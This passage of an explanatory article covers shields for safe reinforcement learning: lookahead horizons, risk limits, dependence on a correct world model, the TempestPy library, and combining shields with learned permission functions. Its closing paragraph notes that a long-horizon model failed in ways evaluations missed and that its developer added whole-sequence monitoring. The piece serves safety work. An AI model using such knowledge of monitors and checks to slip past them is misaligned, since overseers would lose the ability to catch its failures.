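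Caution can hinder learning, because a shield that blocks every uncertain action never collects the data that would show some of them are safe. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps when it explores at random. This helped the agent find better routes in some tests, but it also means that the shield does not make training safe. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the cautious shield was not always safer in the end, because it tended to keep the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, when there might have been a safer one among the states it had seldom visited.

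The paper's "crossroads" test shows delayed harm. The agent chooses one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the higher-reward road, and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With a shield that looked at least 100 steps ahead, it took the safe road, and no runs were unsafe. If the risk were the same at every step, the total would have exceeded the shield's 5% limit long before step 75, so most of the danger probably lies near the end of the road.

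Looking further ahead can also reduce the reward an agent earns. In another test, a spacecraft-like agent earned reward by visiting checkpoints near a source of gravity. Extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

Counting transitions works only when the states are few enough to visit repeatedly. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous states such as positions and speeds. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features, estimates the weights from data, and allows for the error in the estimate. The result is a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with high probability. The designer must supply the features and an initial safe set.

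Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee covers one calculation on a set fixed in advance, with separate data for each stage. In practice, a shield would reuse its data to search for a larger set and update itself repeatedly, and they note that the guarantee does not automatically extend to this. The theory motivates their online shield, but anyone who deploys it needs a further argument that it is safe.

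### What the guarantee depends on

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* identifies the main limit of shielding, which is that its guarantees "are always relative to the world model." A shield can ensure that a drone never enters a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building.

An error in the probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose the designer of the small grid sets the risk limit at 10%, so the shield permits the drone to move east from 3A at a calculated risk of 9%. If the wind displaces the drone 30% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, the true risk of this move is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The shield still permits the move because its calculation and proof assume the weaker wind.

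Writing the model has also kept most researchers from using shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute the low uptake partly to a lack of convenient software. Their library, TempestPy, lets a programmer build a shield in a few lines of Python by specifying the model, the unsafe outcome, the horizon and the risk limit. The shield then works with standard reinforcement learning software. For a family of grid worlds, their tools also write the model automatically.

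One of these worlds has a slippery path beside lava, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents kept their distance from the lava, had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

The software reduces the programming required, but the user still has to do most of the modelling. Outside the supplied grid worlds, this means describing the environment in a specialised language and writing a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The current version also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to address this limitation and to generate models for some robotics simulators.

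### Labels or a model

| | Learned permission function | Model-based shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Human verdicts on many actions | Forbidden states, a risk limit, and a model or data to estimate one |
| What it guarantees | At best, an error rate on actions like the labelled ones | A limit on risk if the model is right, and on total risk only in some designs |
| Delayed harm | Covered if the labellers foresaw it | Covered up to the horizon h |
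| What it can express | Anything people can recognise in a single case | Anything that the model's states can represent |

The last row often determines the choice. Neither a model nor a written rule can easily capture "too frightening for a seven-year-old". The physics of a robot arm, however, is well understood, and thousands of human judgements would be a poor substitute for it.

Shields can also enforce some duties, which a filter that judges single actions handles badly. "Deliver the package within 30 minutes" works as a prohibition, because the model can mark a missed deadline as a forbidden state. The shield then blocks any detour that would leave too little time. A duty with no deadline is harder to enforce, because at every moment the agent might still fulfil it later. A shield can at least keep the duty achievable, for instance by stopping the drone from using the battery charge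 it needs to reach its destination.

### Combining the two

In one combination, people define the forbidden outcomes and a model finds the actions that lead to them. In the small grid, a person marks two cells as forbidden, and the program calculates that the drone should not move east from 3A. If the forbidden outcomes are too varied to list, a classifier trained on human labels can identify which states belong in U. The planner in *Look Before You Leap* came close to this by using a Blocker's catastrophe score to compare sequences of actions in a learned model.

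People generally find it easier to recognise a bad outcome than an early step towards it, and one label on an outcome replaces labels on all the actions that could cause it. A mistake in that one label can therefore change the calculated risk of all those actions. If the labeller forgets to mark 5B, the calculated risk of moving north from 4A falls from 0.1 to 0, and the shield permits the drone to go there. If the labeller marks 4B as forbidden by mistake, the risk of moving north from 3A rises from 0 to 0.1 and the risk of moving east rises to 1, so a limit of 5% leaves no permitted move in 3A. Outcome labels therefore deserve much more checking than ordinary training examples, and this is practical because there are fewer of them.

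A designer can also run a shield and a learned permission function side by side and execute only actions that pass both. A delivery robot might use the shield to avoid collisions and the learned function to stay out of rooms where people want privacy. But the shield calculates risk assuming that the agent can take the safest action later. Suppose the shield lets the robot speed towards a person because the robot could swerve into a side room, but the permission function then blocks it from entering that room. The robot can no longer use the escape that made its speed acceptable. To avoid this, the shield should calculate V_h(s) using only actions that the permission function would also permit, and the fallback action must pass both checks too.

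For a recommender, a useful shield would need a model of how each video changes what a viewer wants and feels. If that model were wrong, the shield could make useless judgements with high confidence. A viewer-set limit on the share of videos about one subject is less ambitious but probably more dependable.

Agents that use software for hours are in a similar position, because nobody can list the states of a company's computer systems or the probabilities of moving between them. Some developers have started to monitor sequences of actions instead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access and added monitoring of whole sequences, among other measures, before restoring limited use.
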